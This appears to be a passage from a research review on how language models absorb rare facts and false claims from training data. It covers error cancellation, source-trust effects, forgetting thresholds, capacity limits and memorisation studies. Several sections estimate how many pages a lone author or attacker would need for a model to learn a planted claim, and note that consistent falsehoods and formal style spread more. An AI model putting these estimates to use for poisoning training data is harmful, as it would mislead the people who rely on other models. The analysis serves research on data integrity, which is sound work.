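This supports the table only indirectly, because Nakkiran and colleagues compared confidence with correct answers, averaged over many questions, and did not count claims in a corpus. A model could pass their test and still assign far too much or too little probability to one village founder.

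### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the probabilities a model would reach after enough passes through the data, and training may end before a rare text gets that far. Frequency matching would give the claims about Speck and Shepard's invented person nearly all the probability, since no other text competed with them, but one exposure left them far below that level. The formula doesn't predict how many exposures a fact needs.

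Nor does the formula reflect the order of training, although an early page has longer to fade than a late one.

It also treats every context as separate. In practice, pages that never use the word "capital", such as reports of ministers arriving in Paris, also weaken the effect of a false claim that Lyon is the French capital. Where K is large, each of these pages has part of the effect of another copy of the true claim. An obscure subject has fewer such pages, so the model's prediction depends more on what is usual for similar subjects.

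Common claims can be false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models follow truth or plausibility when the two differ. The examples in the prompt were obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, or common misconceptions, so a model that relies on plausibility will do badly on them. During pretraining, performance switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility without steadily improving, so more training alone doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a plausible falsehood.

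Post-training changes the probabilities again. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before answering both made models' confidence systematically diverge from their accuracy. We therefore can't infer from a claim's share of the corpus how often a finished chatbot will repeat it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Plenty of false or meaningless text gets past the filters. What becomes of it depends on whether the errors agree.

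Suppose ten pages name the village school's true founder and 250 pages each name a different wrong person. A model that matches these frequencies gives the true name only 10/260 of the probability, or 3.8%. But each wrong name gets 0.4%, so the true name is still ten times as likely as any other name, and greedy decoding picks it every time. If all 250 pages gave the same wrong name, that name would get 96% of the probability, and greedy decoding would pick it instead.

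Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using invented facts that could not have been in the model's pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs from simulated sources. Each source stated a fixed share of the facts correctly and replaced the rest with random alternatives of the same type, such as one country for another. With 100 sources that were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of its sources.

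The idea goes back to *Transcendence* (2024), which found in chess and in a toy classification task that a model can outperform the experts it imitates if their errors are diverse and the sampling temperature is low. The difference between temperatures shows that the model's probabilities still contain the errors, but they are too scattered for any one of them to be the most probable output.

Abreu and colleagues note that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, which do not cancel out. In a further experiment, the simulated sources wrote more about what they knew and less about what they had wrong. When there were enough sources and they kept closely enough to what they knew, the model could be highly accurate even though each source knew only a small fraction of the facts. This may help with real specialist subjects, where most of the people who write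 know something, but it offers no protection on a subject where the only people who write have an interest in lying.

#### Experiments with consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared scattered and consistent errors. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

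Researchers usually compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. When errors are random, this comparison is misleading for the same reason as in the village example. A model that only matches frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution and splits the other half among many wrong ones, so the correct solution is more probable than any one of them even if the model has no preference for it.

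Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong solution his program could have generated. Under this measure, pure frequency matching gives the correct solution exactly 50%.

Models with 86 million weights assigned 59.0% to the correct solution when it competed with random errors, though the usual measure would have put the figure at 77.6%. When it competed with the consistent false rule, they assigned it 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. Random errors therefore got about nine points less than frequency matching predicts, while consistent errors got no less than it predicts.

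This advantage persisted when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. In a related test with four random errors for every correct solution, matching those frequencies would give the correct solution 20%, but the models gave it 36%.

A consistent false rule had more influence on the models as it became more common. When 60% of the solutions in a corpus followed the rule, the smallest models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of test pairs. When 80% of the solutions followed it, they did so in 90% of pairs.

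Krestnikov repeated the main comparison on larger models and new problems. He also added a corpus in which the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten wrong answers appeared. The errors looked varied, but the model could learn to predict them. The correct solution's share of the probability was:

| Weights | Random errors | One false rule | Errors predictable from a digit |
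|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

At a similar size, the correct solution was still nearly twice as likely as the particular wrong one that the corpus would have used, so the last column doesn't mean that the models chose the predicted falsehood over the truth. A share below 50% could also mean that the model was less sure of the arithmetic in general.

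A test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and trained models on an equal mix of true and altered text. The models showed no preference for the true version.

These results come from one researcher's preprint, which used models far smaller than commercial ones. Krestnikov also withdrew his earlier explanation, that models favour whichever set of answers is easier to compress, after two of the experiments behind it failed under the better measure. Probability did shift from one unusual false rule to the truth, and he doesn't know why.

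There is also reason to doubt that the nine-point advantage would extend to rare facts. Correct solutions to similar problems follow the same rules, so learning one can help with the next, but learning who founded one village school doesn't help a model learn who founded another. For isolated facts, the main protection against random errors may be that the probability is split among many different wrong answers.

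#### Random text still has a cost

Gibberish, like scattered errors, has little lasting effect because each random string makes different tokens more likely in unrelated contexts, so the effects don't add up. But a large amount of random text can still do harm. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on made-up biographies. One eighth of the tokens described people whose details the model saw 100 times each. The other seven eighths, which they called junk, came from a pool of 100 million other people, who appeared less than once each on average. With the junk included, the models stored as little as a twentieth as much about the repeated people, even though they saw those people just as often as they did without it.

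The researchers then replaced the junk with biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times. These repeated biographies did not reduce storage of the useful facts at all. This fits the gradient argument well. Once a model has learned those 1,000 people, further repetition changes its weights very little, which leaves them free to store other facts.

The harmful junk in this experiment consisted of fluent, consistent biographies, each about a person mentioned almost nowhere else. Although these documents were rare and hard to replace, the models learned a negligible amount from any single one. Together, the biographies crowded out facts that appeared more often.

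### How models learn to trust a source

Training can make some pages count for more than others, whereas frequency matching counts every page equally. If text with a certain label or style has usually agreed with the rest of the data, a model may learn more from new text with the same label or style. Researchers call this trust, though it doesn't require any judgement about honesty.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, putting a special token at the start of every useful biography undid most of the damage from junk data. With 100 exposures, junk reduced storage by a factor of two instead of twenty. With 300, the models stored as much as they had after 100 exposures without junk. The token had no meaning before training, so the models must have learned from the data that it marked text worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph.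 However, the token marked facts that were repeated, and the experiment didn't test whether a model can recognise an accurate source.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, did vary accuracy. They worked with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and gave famous people meaningless aliases. The experiment had two stages:

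1. They fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions saying who each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other contradicted them.
2. They fine-tuned it on definitions of new aliases, again with the two strings but without any questions. Nothing except the string now indicated which definitions to rely on.

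The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically clear.

The team's leading explanation uses the same idea as the similarity term K. They measured the gradients after the first stage and found that those from definitions with the reliable string aligned more closely with those from the matching questions. Updating on such a definition therefore improved the answers more. They couldn't establish why training produces this alignment.

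A usually reliable label can also help a model learn a false claim. In one variant, each string correctly indicated whether a definition was true or false only 95% of the time. The model learned false definitions with the usually reliable string better than true definitions with the usually unreliable one. If the same thing happens in pretraining, a falsehood in a normally accurate source would do more damage than it would if every document counted equally.

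Style can serve as a label too. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion weights) on both versions in equal numbers. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper version's claims a higher probability 64% of the time. It gave correctly spelled versions a higher probability than poorly spelled ones 60% of the time. In tests on Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

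The team suspected that models learn these preferences because some kinds of text agree with the rest of the training data more often than others. To test this, they attached invented newspaper names to conflicting claims and varied how much other text supported each group of newspapers. The model came to favour the group whose claims had usually matched the majority, even for claims about people whom no other text mentioned. Varying the support in the same way could also remove the preference for newspaper style over novels, and reversed it when the novels had nine supporting texts for every one supporting the newspapers.

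All three studies used artificial data, and none covers the pretraining of a commercial model on real web pages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed their effect in models with about 1 billion weights, and it was stronger in larger models, which suggests it could matter at commercial scale. But both the effect and the model's general performance weakened as they increased the number of examples per update, so the effect's strength in pretraining is hard to predict.

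If these preferences do carry over, they would matter most for topics with few documents. A hundred thousand pages about Paris will outweigh one false page, however well written it is. But when two pages give different founders for a village school, frequency matching predicts that the model is equally likely to give either name, so a slight preference for formal prose would be enough to determine which one it gives.

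## How often must a rare fact appear before a model can use it?

A model usually can't give a fact as an answer if the fact appeared only once in its training data. This is the main difficulty for the argument about rare documents, because a fact that only one author knows may appear only once.

Speck and Shepard measured a gain of about 0.04 nats per token after one exposure. Raising the probability of a village school founder's name from 0.001 to 0.5 requires a gain of 6.2 nats. At that rate, a model would need about 160 exposures, even if it forgot nothing between them. This figure is only illustrative, because names may gain more than the average token and larger models learn more from each exposure.

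*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall of a fact as a function of how many times the model has encountered it, because there is probably no exact count at which a model has learned a fact. Recall after one, ten or a hundred encounters also depends on the model and the rest of its training data.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

The best-known measurement comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each of a set of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They then tested models whose training data was public. The largest, BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

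These counts overstate how often the answer appears in the corpus. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. If a fact has a count of ten documents, only about three of them might state it.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without any of the documents they had counted for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

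This is a direct test of counterfactual influence, and the result is awkward for the argument. The documents about rare facts had no substitutes, yet removing all of them made little difference to the answers. (It doesn't follow that a single page about a common fact matters more, since those questions lost hundreds or thousands of documents at once.)

Later work found some learning at very low counts. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with 1 billion weights throughout pretraining. It reported a gain of 8% for facts that appeared 1 to 10 times and a loss of 5.2% for facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, so frequency alone doesn't determine what a model remembers.

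### Stored facts and usable facts

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM-style model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion weights to do well on questions about rare facts. Newer models have done much better than that extrapolation suggests, at least on facts from Wikipedia.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer and asked for the answer. To test whether it could use the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and its reverse would ask which band played its first show at that club. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of the gradable attempts.

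GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts usable without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts usable with reasoning first | about 96% | about 83% |

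Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the less popular facts but couldn't use more than a third of them when it had to answer immediately. When it reasoned first, it could use many of the facts it had otherwise failed to recall, even though the questions didn't require multi-step inference. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps the model recall facts it has stored, because it helped much less with facts the model hadn't stored.

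Larger models stored far more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither had stored nor could work out fell from 85% for the model with 1 billion weights to 23% for the one with 27 billion.

These are the strongest results for rare facts in recent commercial models, but page views are a poor guide to how often a fact appears in training data. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and developers are likely to favour it when they choose their data. A fact from a Wikipedia page with few readers may still appear many times in training, so we can infer little from the 94.5% figure about a fact that appears in one blog post.

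### How facts fade between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured learning and forgetting directly in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training OLMo, an open model, from saved copies and inserted 120 invented passages, including an account of a government on Mars. They inserted 40 passages once, 40 as ten identical copies and 40 in ten different wordings, spacing the repeated insertions 100 updates (about 420 million tokens) apart.

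After each insertion, the model became better at completing sentences about the passage, and then part of the gain faded. If t₁ and t₂ are two times since the last insertion, the share of the original gain lost between them is roughly

a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

When the version with 7 billion weights was shown identical copies midway through its training, a was 0.25, so the model lost about a quarter of its gain between 10 and 100 updates after the last copy, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000.

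If this continues, the gain eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues argue that there is a "learnability threshold": if a fact comes round less often than this, each gain disappears before the next exposure and the model never learns it, however long training lasts. Extending their measurements gives these thresholds for identical copies and paraphrases:

- About 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens for the model with 7 billion weights
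- About 13 to 135 billion tokens for the model with 1 billion weights, leaving out an early stage at which its training was unstable
- About 2 to 9 billion tokens for the larger model with batches one sixteenth of the usual size

The smaller batches contained as many tokens as Speck and Shepard's. Speck and Shepard also used a much smaller model, so it isn't surprising that the effect of their passage about an invented person faded within 2.5 billion tokens.

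An author has little control over how far apart their pages appear in training, because developers usually shuffle their data. Ten pages will on average be 100 billion tokens apart in a run of 1 trillion tokens, and 1.5 trillion apart in a run of 15 trillion. By this account, training the same model on more text can leave the same ten pages too far apart for it to learn from them.

The thresholds are very uncertain. Chang and colleagues followed the model for about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, and even the lowest estimate for the larger model at its normal batch size is more than ten times that length. If forgetting slows later, there may be no threshold. They also measured the probability of the right words, not whether the model would produce them in an answer.

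### Competition for space in the model

A model can also fail to learn a fact because its weights are better used for other text. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on invented biographies, the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Each biography contained about 48 bits, not counting the name, so a model with 100 million weights could store roughly four million biographies after 1,000 exposures to each, and about half as many after 100.

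These models may have needed only 100 exposures because they had nothing else to learn. When the researchers added their junk biographies, the models stored about 1.3 times less even after 1,000 exposures than they had after 100 exposures without the junk.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million weights learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training tokens, but recalled 80% of the facts when the biographies made up 40%.

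Training for longer didn't compensate for a lower share of biographies. The dataset's size implies that the successful model was trained on each biography about 100 times, or once every 320 million tokens. When biographies made up only 20% of the text and training lasted four times as long, the model was trained on each one about 200 times, or once every 640 million tokens, and still learned almost nothing. A model with 70 million weights failed even after about 3,000 exposures. The spacing between exposures therefore matters as well as their number.

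Gu and colleagues explain this by capacity rather than forgetting. Suppose that a model with capacity M has a loss on web text of

C + A · M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. Using one more unit of capacity for web text lowers this loss by α · A · M^(−α−1). Using it to store a fact lowers the loss roughly in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the training data. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if f is above a threshold, which depends on model size as follows:

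f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so it has spare capacity for rarer facts. The team tested the formula by training models of different sizes on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely different rates. The frequency needed for 80% accuracy was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted exponent of 1.283. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

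This theory also predicts that deleting some facts can help a model learn the others, and an experiment with biographies supported this. A model with 410 million weights learned almost none of the biographies when trained on the full set, but reached 37% accuracy when the researchers kept only half of them, so that each appeared more often. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was nearly zero. An author who wants a model to learn something may therefore do better to repeat one fact than to publish many different ones.

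Real facts vary in difficulty, so learning probably won't begin as suddenly across a whole corpus. The numerical format used in training may also change the threshold. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models learn rare facts more slowly when pretrained with four-bit numbers instead of more precise ones. Its experiments train models on text about invented people, with some groups appearing more often than others and new wording each time.

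### Why varied wording helps

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, even on reworded test sentences. But the gains from copies faded faster, and after 2,000 updates the two had similar effects. The experiment therefore provides only modest support for varying the wording.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger difference in earlier work. Models trained on a single fixed biography per person could memorise it word for word but could use almost none of its facts to answer questions. When the biographies varied enough in wording, the models could use the facts flexibly.

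The likely reason is that a fixed text offers shortcuts. If a biography always names a woman's university and then her employer, the model can learn to predict the employer from the previous sentence, which doesn't help it answer a question about her job that contains only her name. If the sentences change order and wording at each exposure, her name is the only reliable clue. The parts of the updates that depend on particular phrases then largely cancel out, while the parts that connect her name to her employer add up.

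Short statements can also help. Gu and colleagues added compact entries to a set of Wikipedia biographies, each giving just a name, a date of birth and an occupation, while keeping the biographies' total share of the training text the same. Each fact therefore appeared more often in the same amount of text. The model learned four times as many facts when the entries amounted to 10% of the original biographies' length, and 20 times as many when they amounted to 30%.

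Repeating a fact within one page probably helps less than repeating it across pages. If a page names a founder several times, the model can predict the later mentions by copying the name from earlier in the text, so those mentions change its weights less. The model can't do this across separate pages, which will also survive deduplication if their wording differs enough.

### Facts that appear exactly once

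*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced a theory connecting facts stated only once with models' tendency to invent things. It uses a statistical rule from Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953. Under this rule, the chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

This is because an observation picked at random from a sample has no match among the others only if it occurred once. The next observation comes from the same source, so it should be about as likely to have no match in the sample.

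Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about who founded various schools, and 250 of the schools appear in only one statement. The singleton rate is 250/1,000, or 25%. Another statement drawn from the same source would have about a 25% chance of being about a school the corpus hadn't mentioned.

Now suppose a model writes statements of this kind and is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. It should give about 25% of its probability to founders of schools it has never seen, but it has no way to know who they were. If each school has 100 equally plausible founders, 99% of these guesses will be wrong, and about 24.75% of the model's statements will be false. In general,

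error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small corrections

where the corrections depend on the amount of data and on how many plausible falsehoods there are for each truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the idea to questions and answers, counting the prompts that appear exactly once in training with an answer other than "I don't know".

The bound is consistent with models learning a fact from one statement. In the example, the model could memorise all 250 single statements and still be wrong about 25% of the time, because its errors concern schools that the corpus never mentions.

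The main objection is that a model doesn't have to be calibrated. A model that only repeated statements from its training data would make no errors in this example. It would be miscalibrated by about 25%, so the lower bound on its error rate would fall to zero. A chatbot can also decline to answer. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes a tension between calibration and avoiding errors, since perfect calibration on rare facts could force a model to assign probability to claims it has never seen. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training often disturbs calibration, so the bound applies more to base models than to finished chatbots.

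It also applies only to arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model can't work out from a rule. The count is also informative only if the statements are independent. Copying every page about the schools would reduce the singleton rate to zero, but the model would still learn nothing about the missing schools.

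### How many statements would a lone author need?

Gu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for larger models. Their model with 410 million weights reached 80% accuracy when each biography appeared once every 320 million tokens. If the required frequency keeps falling with the measured exponent of 1.152, the numbers for a training run of 15 trillion tokens would be:

| Weights in the model | Average gap between statements | Statements needed |
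|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8 billion tokens | about 1,800 |
| 70 billion | 120 billion tokens | about 130 |
| 700 billion | 1.7 trillion tokens | about 9 |

The last row extrapolates to a model about 1,700 times larger than the one in the experiment, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate would be about 3 statements with the theoretical exponent of 1.283 and about 27 with an exponent of 1. The biographies were short and simple, which probably made them easier to learn than facts in ordinary prose.

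Chang and colleagues' thresholds suggest lower numbers for the model with 7 billion weights, between about 13 and 210 statements in 15 trillion tokens. They estimate when repeated exposures start to add up, whereas Gu and colleagues estimate when the model usually answers correctly. Together, the results suggest that a model of this size needs at least dozens of statements of a fact, and perhaps thousands.

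Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models with the same total number of weights stored only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much knowledge as these models, so the total number of weights is a better guide to how much a model can store than the number it uses for each token.

One page is therefore unlikely to be enough for an arbitrary fact, even in a very large model. Ten differently worded pages might be enough in the largest models, if they all pass the filters and nobody contradicts them. One person could easily write that many, and fewer would be needed if the developer trained on them more than once. The same pages would probably have no effect on a model small enough to run on a laptop.

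One page can be enough if the model can retrieve it when answering. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, and accuracy improved most on questions about rare facts. When a simple search program had to find the paragraph instead, it did slightly worse for rare facts, but the models were still more accurate with it than without it.

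## Which individual documents does a model store?

Models memorise most documents very little and a few almost completely. A text counts as memorised to the extent that training on it improves a model's predictions of it. Predicting a text better is easier for a model than answering questions about it. Repetition explains much of the difference between documents, but storing something seen only once can also make a model more accurate.

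### Why memorising a single example can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a program that learns well may have to memorise single examples. His theory covers classification, in which a program learns to label examples such as photographs of birds. Photographs with the same label come in many kinds, such as the bird in close-up, among leaves or in the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. If only one training photograph shows a rare kind, that photograph may be the program's only evidence of how to label others like it.

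Suppose there are 50,000 kinds. The second most common appears half as often as the most common, the third appears a third as often, and so on. A program trains on 50,000 photographs with ten equally common labels. Feldman's figures for this case work out as follows:

- About 8,500 of the photographs, or 17%, are the only ones of their kind.
- By Turing and Good's rule, about 17% of future photographs will be of kinds missing from the training data. The program has to guess at these and gets nine in ten wrong, so its error rate can't be lower than about 15%.
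- The 8,500 kinds seen once will together make up about 8% of future photographs. A program that ignored its single examples would have to guess at these too, which would raise its error rate by about 7 percentage points, to 22%.

Many of the 8,500 photographs aren't worth storing, because the rarest kinds make up fewer than one in 500,000 photographs and will probably never come up again. But the program has exactly one photograph of each kind, so it can't distinguish the useful ones from the useless ones and has to store them all to avoid the extra errors.

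The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If most labels are right and nothing else in the data helps determine a particular one, the program does best to store it, even though it will sometimes store a mistake. When the data contains many other photographs of the same kind, the program can instead infer the right label from them. This supports the attacker's version of the argument about rare documents, because a false claim about a subject that no other page mentions is like a wrong label on a one-off photograph.

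Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a model can depend on any one example. In a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues, a model trained this way was 82.7% accurate on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. These methods also add random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

Feldman's theory applies less well to documents than to photographs. One photograph of a bird among leaves helps a model recognize the next one, but the only account of a village fence helps only with questions about that fence, which users may never ask. The theory also describes what the most accurate possible learner would do, but a language model that sees a page once may fall far short of that.

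### Documents with no substitute

Feldman measures memorisation by comparing how often a model predicts an example's training label when trained with and without that example. Zhang and colleagues adapted this comparison to text to produce the counterfactual memorisation score defined earlier.

The models correctly predicted 47.6% of the tokens in news articles from their training data and 31.1% in articles they hadn't seen. An ordinary article would therefore score about 16.5 points, the difference between the two. A soup recipe and a page mixing English with Arabic each scored about 58, a little below the announcement in capitals. Most of the highest-scoring texts were similarly unconventional, including tables and bulleted lists. Reports of specific events usually came next, such as a story about a suspended student in Texas, which scored 28. These reports are written in ordinary prose,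 which is encouraging for writers who record odd incidents.

Near-copies lower a document's score. About 38,000 of the two million news articles had at least one, and among these the correlation between the number of near-copies and the score was −0.39.

The design of the experiment explains why. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents. Suppose a document has k copies besides the original, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn the text. Adding the original then makes a difference only to models that received none of the copies, which has a probability of 0.75^k. One copy would leave the original with 75% of its score, five copies with 24% and ten with 6%.

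The score therefore discounts common knowledge. But a low score doesn't mean the model failed to store the text, because the model may have learned it well from other pages.

These models were very small, with about 112 million weights, slightly fewer than Speck and Shepard's. Their accuracy on new text also started to fall after about five of the 60 passes through the data, so much of the memorisation probably happened after a developer would normally have stopped training. The scores are therefore a better guide to which documents a model memorises most than to how much a commercial model memorises of any one page.

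### How much a model can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation in bits. If a model gives a text a probability of p, an efficient code based on that model can store the text in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. If a passage takes 200 bits with a reference model trained on far more text, and 150 bits with the model under study, then the model under study has memorised 50 bits of the passage. Comparing the two models excludes what could be predicted from a good general knowledge of the language.

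To find the limit, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 6.9 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. When trained on more strings than that, the model stored less of each. Storing every weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight on average.

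Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or about 2 bits for every 1,000 tokens of training text. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely names takes about 10 bits, so even if the model used all its capacity to memorise text, it couldn't store one such name from every 1,000 tokens. A model with 700 billion weights trained on the same amount of text could hold about 170 bits per 1,000 tokens.

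Real models probably store less per weight, because the experiment used models with at most 20 million weights and showed them each string hundreds of times or more. Allen-Zhu and Li found a limit of about 2 bits per weight for facts, even after 1,000 exposures. A model trained on trillions of tokens can't store every page in detail, so it matters which pages take up more than an equal share of its capacity.

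Morris and colleagues also trained a model with 20 million weights on more English web text than it could store. They used passages of 64 tokens and removed every duplicate, so repetition couldn't explain the results. Among the passages the model memorised at all, those with rarer words were memorised more. The passage with the rarest words was a line of Japanese. It ranked third for memorisation, and the model could reproduce all of it when given only the first token. Of the 20 most memorised passages, 17 contained text in other languages.

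A likely reason is that a surprising token produces a large update, and later training does little to undo it if hardly any other passage uses that token. By this reasoning, the Japanese line would have had no special advantage in a corpus with plenty of Japanese.

By contrast, once the training set was large enough, the models completed the average passage from it no more often than passages they had never seen. Any successful completions came from general knowledge of the language. The team used these experiments to derive a formula for how well someone can tell training passages from unseen ones by their loss, and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. For a model trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, the formula predicts that this loss test will do no better than guessing on the average passage. The model with 8 billion weights was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight.

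### Repetition against rarity

The best controlled evidence on repetition comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each book passage, biography and exam question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, so the groups should differ only in the number of copies.

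The researchers then tested whether they could tell inserted texts from those they had left out. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, the table gives the chance that the best of four standard tests rated an inserted text as more familiar than one left out. Guessing would give 50%.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
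| 1 | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| 4 | 62% | 69% | 73% |
| 16 | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

A single copy thus had a small effect on average, and 64 copies made the text almost certain to stand out. With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If that holds at larger scales, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens correspond to about 1,900 in 15 trillion. A model with more than 8 billion weights would probably need fewer, since the larger models memorised more in every comparison.

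Timing also mattered. When the team put the texts only in the first quarter of training, a model with 1 billion weights had forgotten them by the end. When they put them only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout.

The models learned occupations, email addresses and identification codes to different degrees, so a model could store one detail of a biography but not another. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, the larger model could almost always identify a missing detail when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse with only the person's name.

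In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied natural repetition in the training data of two open models, Pythia with 1 billion weights and Amber with 7 billion. They gave each model 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the original text. Passages that occurred more often needed fewer edits. Simple passages, meaning those that a standard compression program could shrink a lot, also needed fewer edits, and the models memorized them after fewer repetitions.

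This seems to contradict Morris and colleagues, who found that models memorise unusual passages best, but the two teams measured different things. A recitation test counts text that the model could have predicted anyway, so a list of consecutive numbers scores well. Morris and colleagues subtract the predictable part, which leaves little to memorise in the list of numbers and a great deal in the line of Japanese. Near-copies of a document likewise raise its recitation score, because they help the model learn the text, but they lower its counterfactual score, because the model could learn much the same text from the other copies.

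The number of copies of a text in the training data is the best single predictor of whether a model can recite it. Rarity is more useful for predicting which of several texts with the same number of copies a model will memorise most, but the evidence mainly concerns rare tokens and atypical formats. There is much less reason to think that models are also more likely to memorise a rare fact written in ordinary English.

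Wei and colleagues came close to testing whether an obscure subject makes a passage easier to store. They inserted passages from popular and little-read books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into training data. They expected models to memorise the popular books better because other web pages discuss them more. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones memorised the popular books slightly better. Download counts are a rough measure of how much other text discusses a book, but the results give no sign that obscurity makes a passage easier to store.

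### Canaries, copyright traps and watermarks

Natural documents differ in too many ways to show exactly why a model stored one of them. Researchers therefore plant canaries, artificial strings that nobody would write by chance, and test whether the model has learned them. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) compared three kinds of canary while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The model memorised strings of rare tokens most easily, then text that a language model had generated, and then random tokens.

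All these strings were rare as whole sequences, because a sequence of random tokens occurs nowhere else. The order suggests that a canary works better when its individual tokens are rare too. Repetition also mattered, though using 16 copies of a rare-token canary instead of one only doubled the measured privacy risk.

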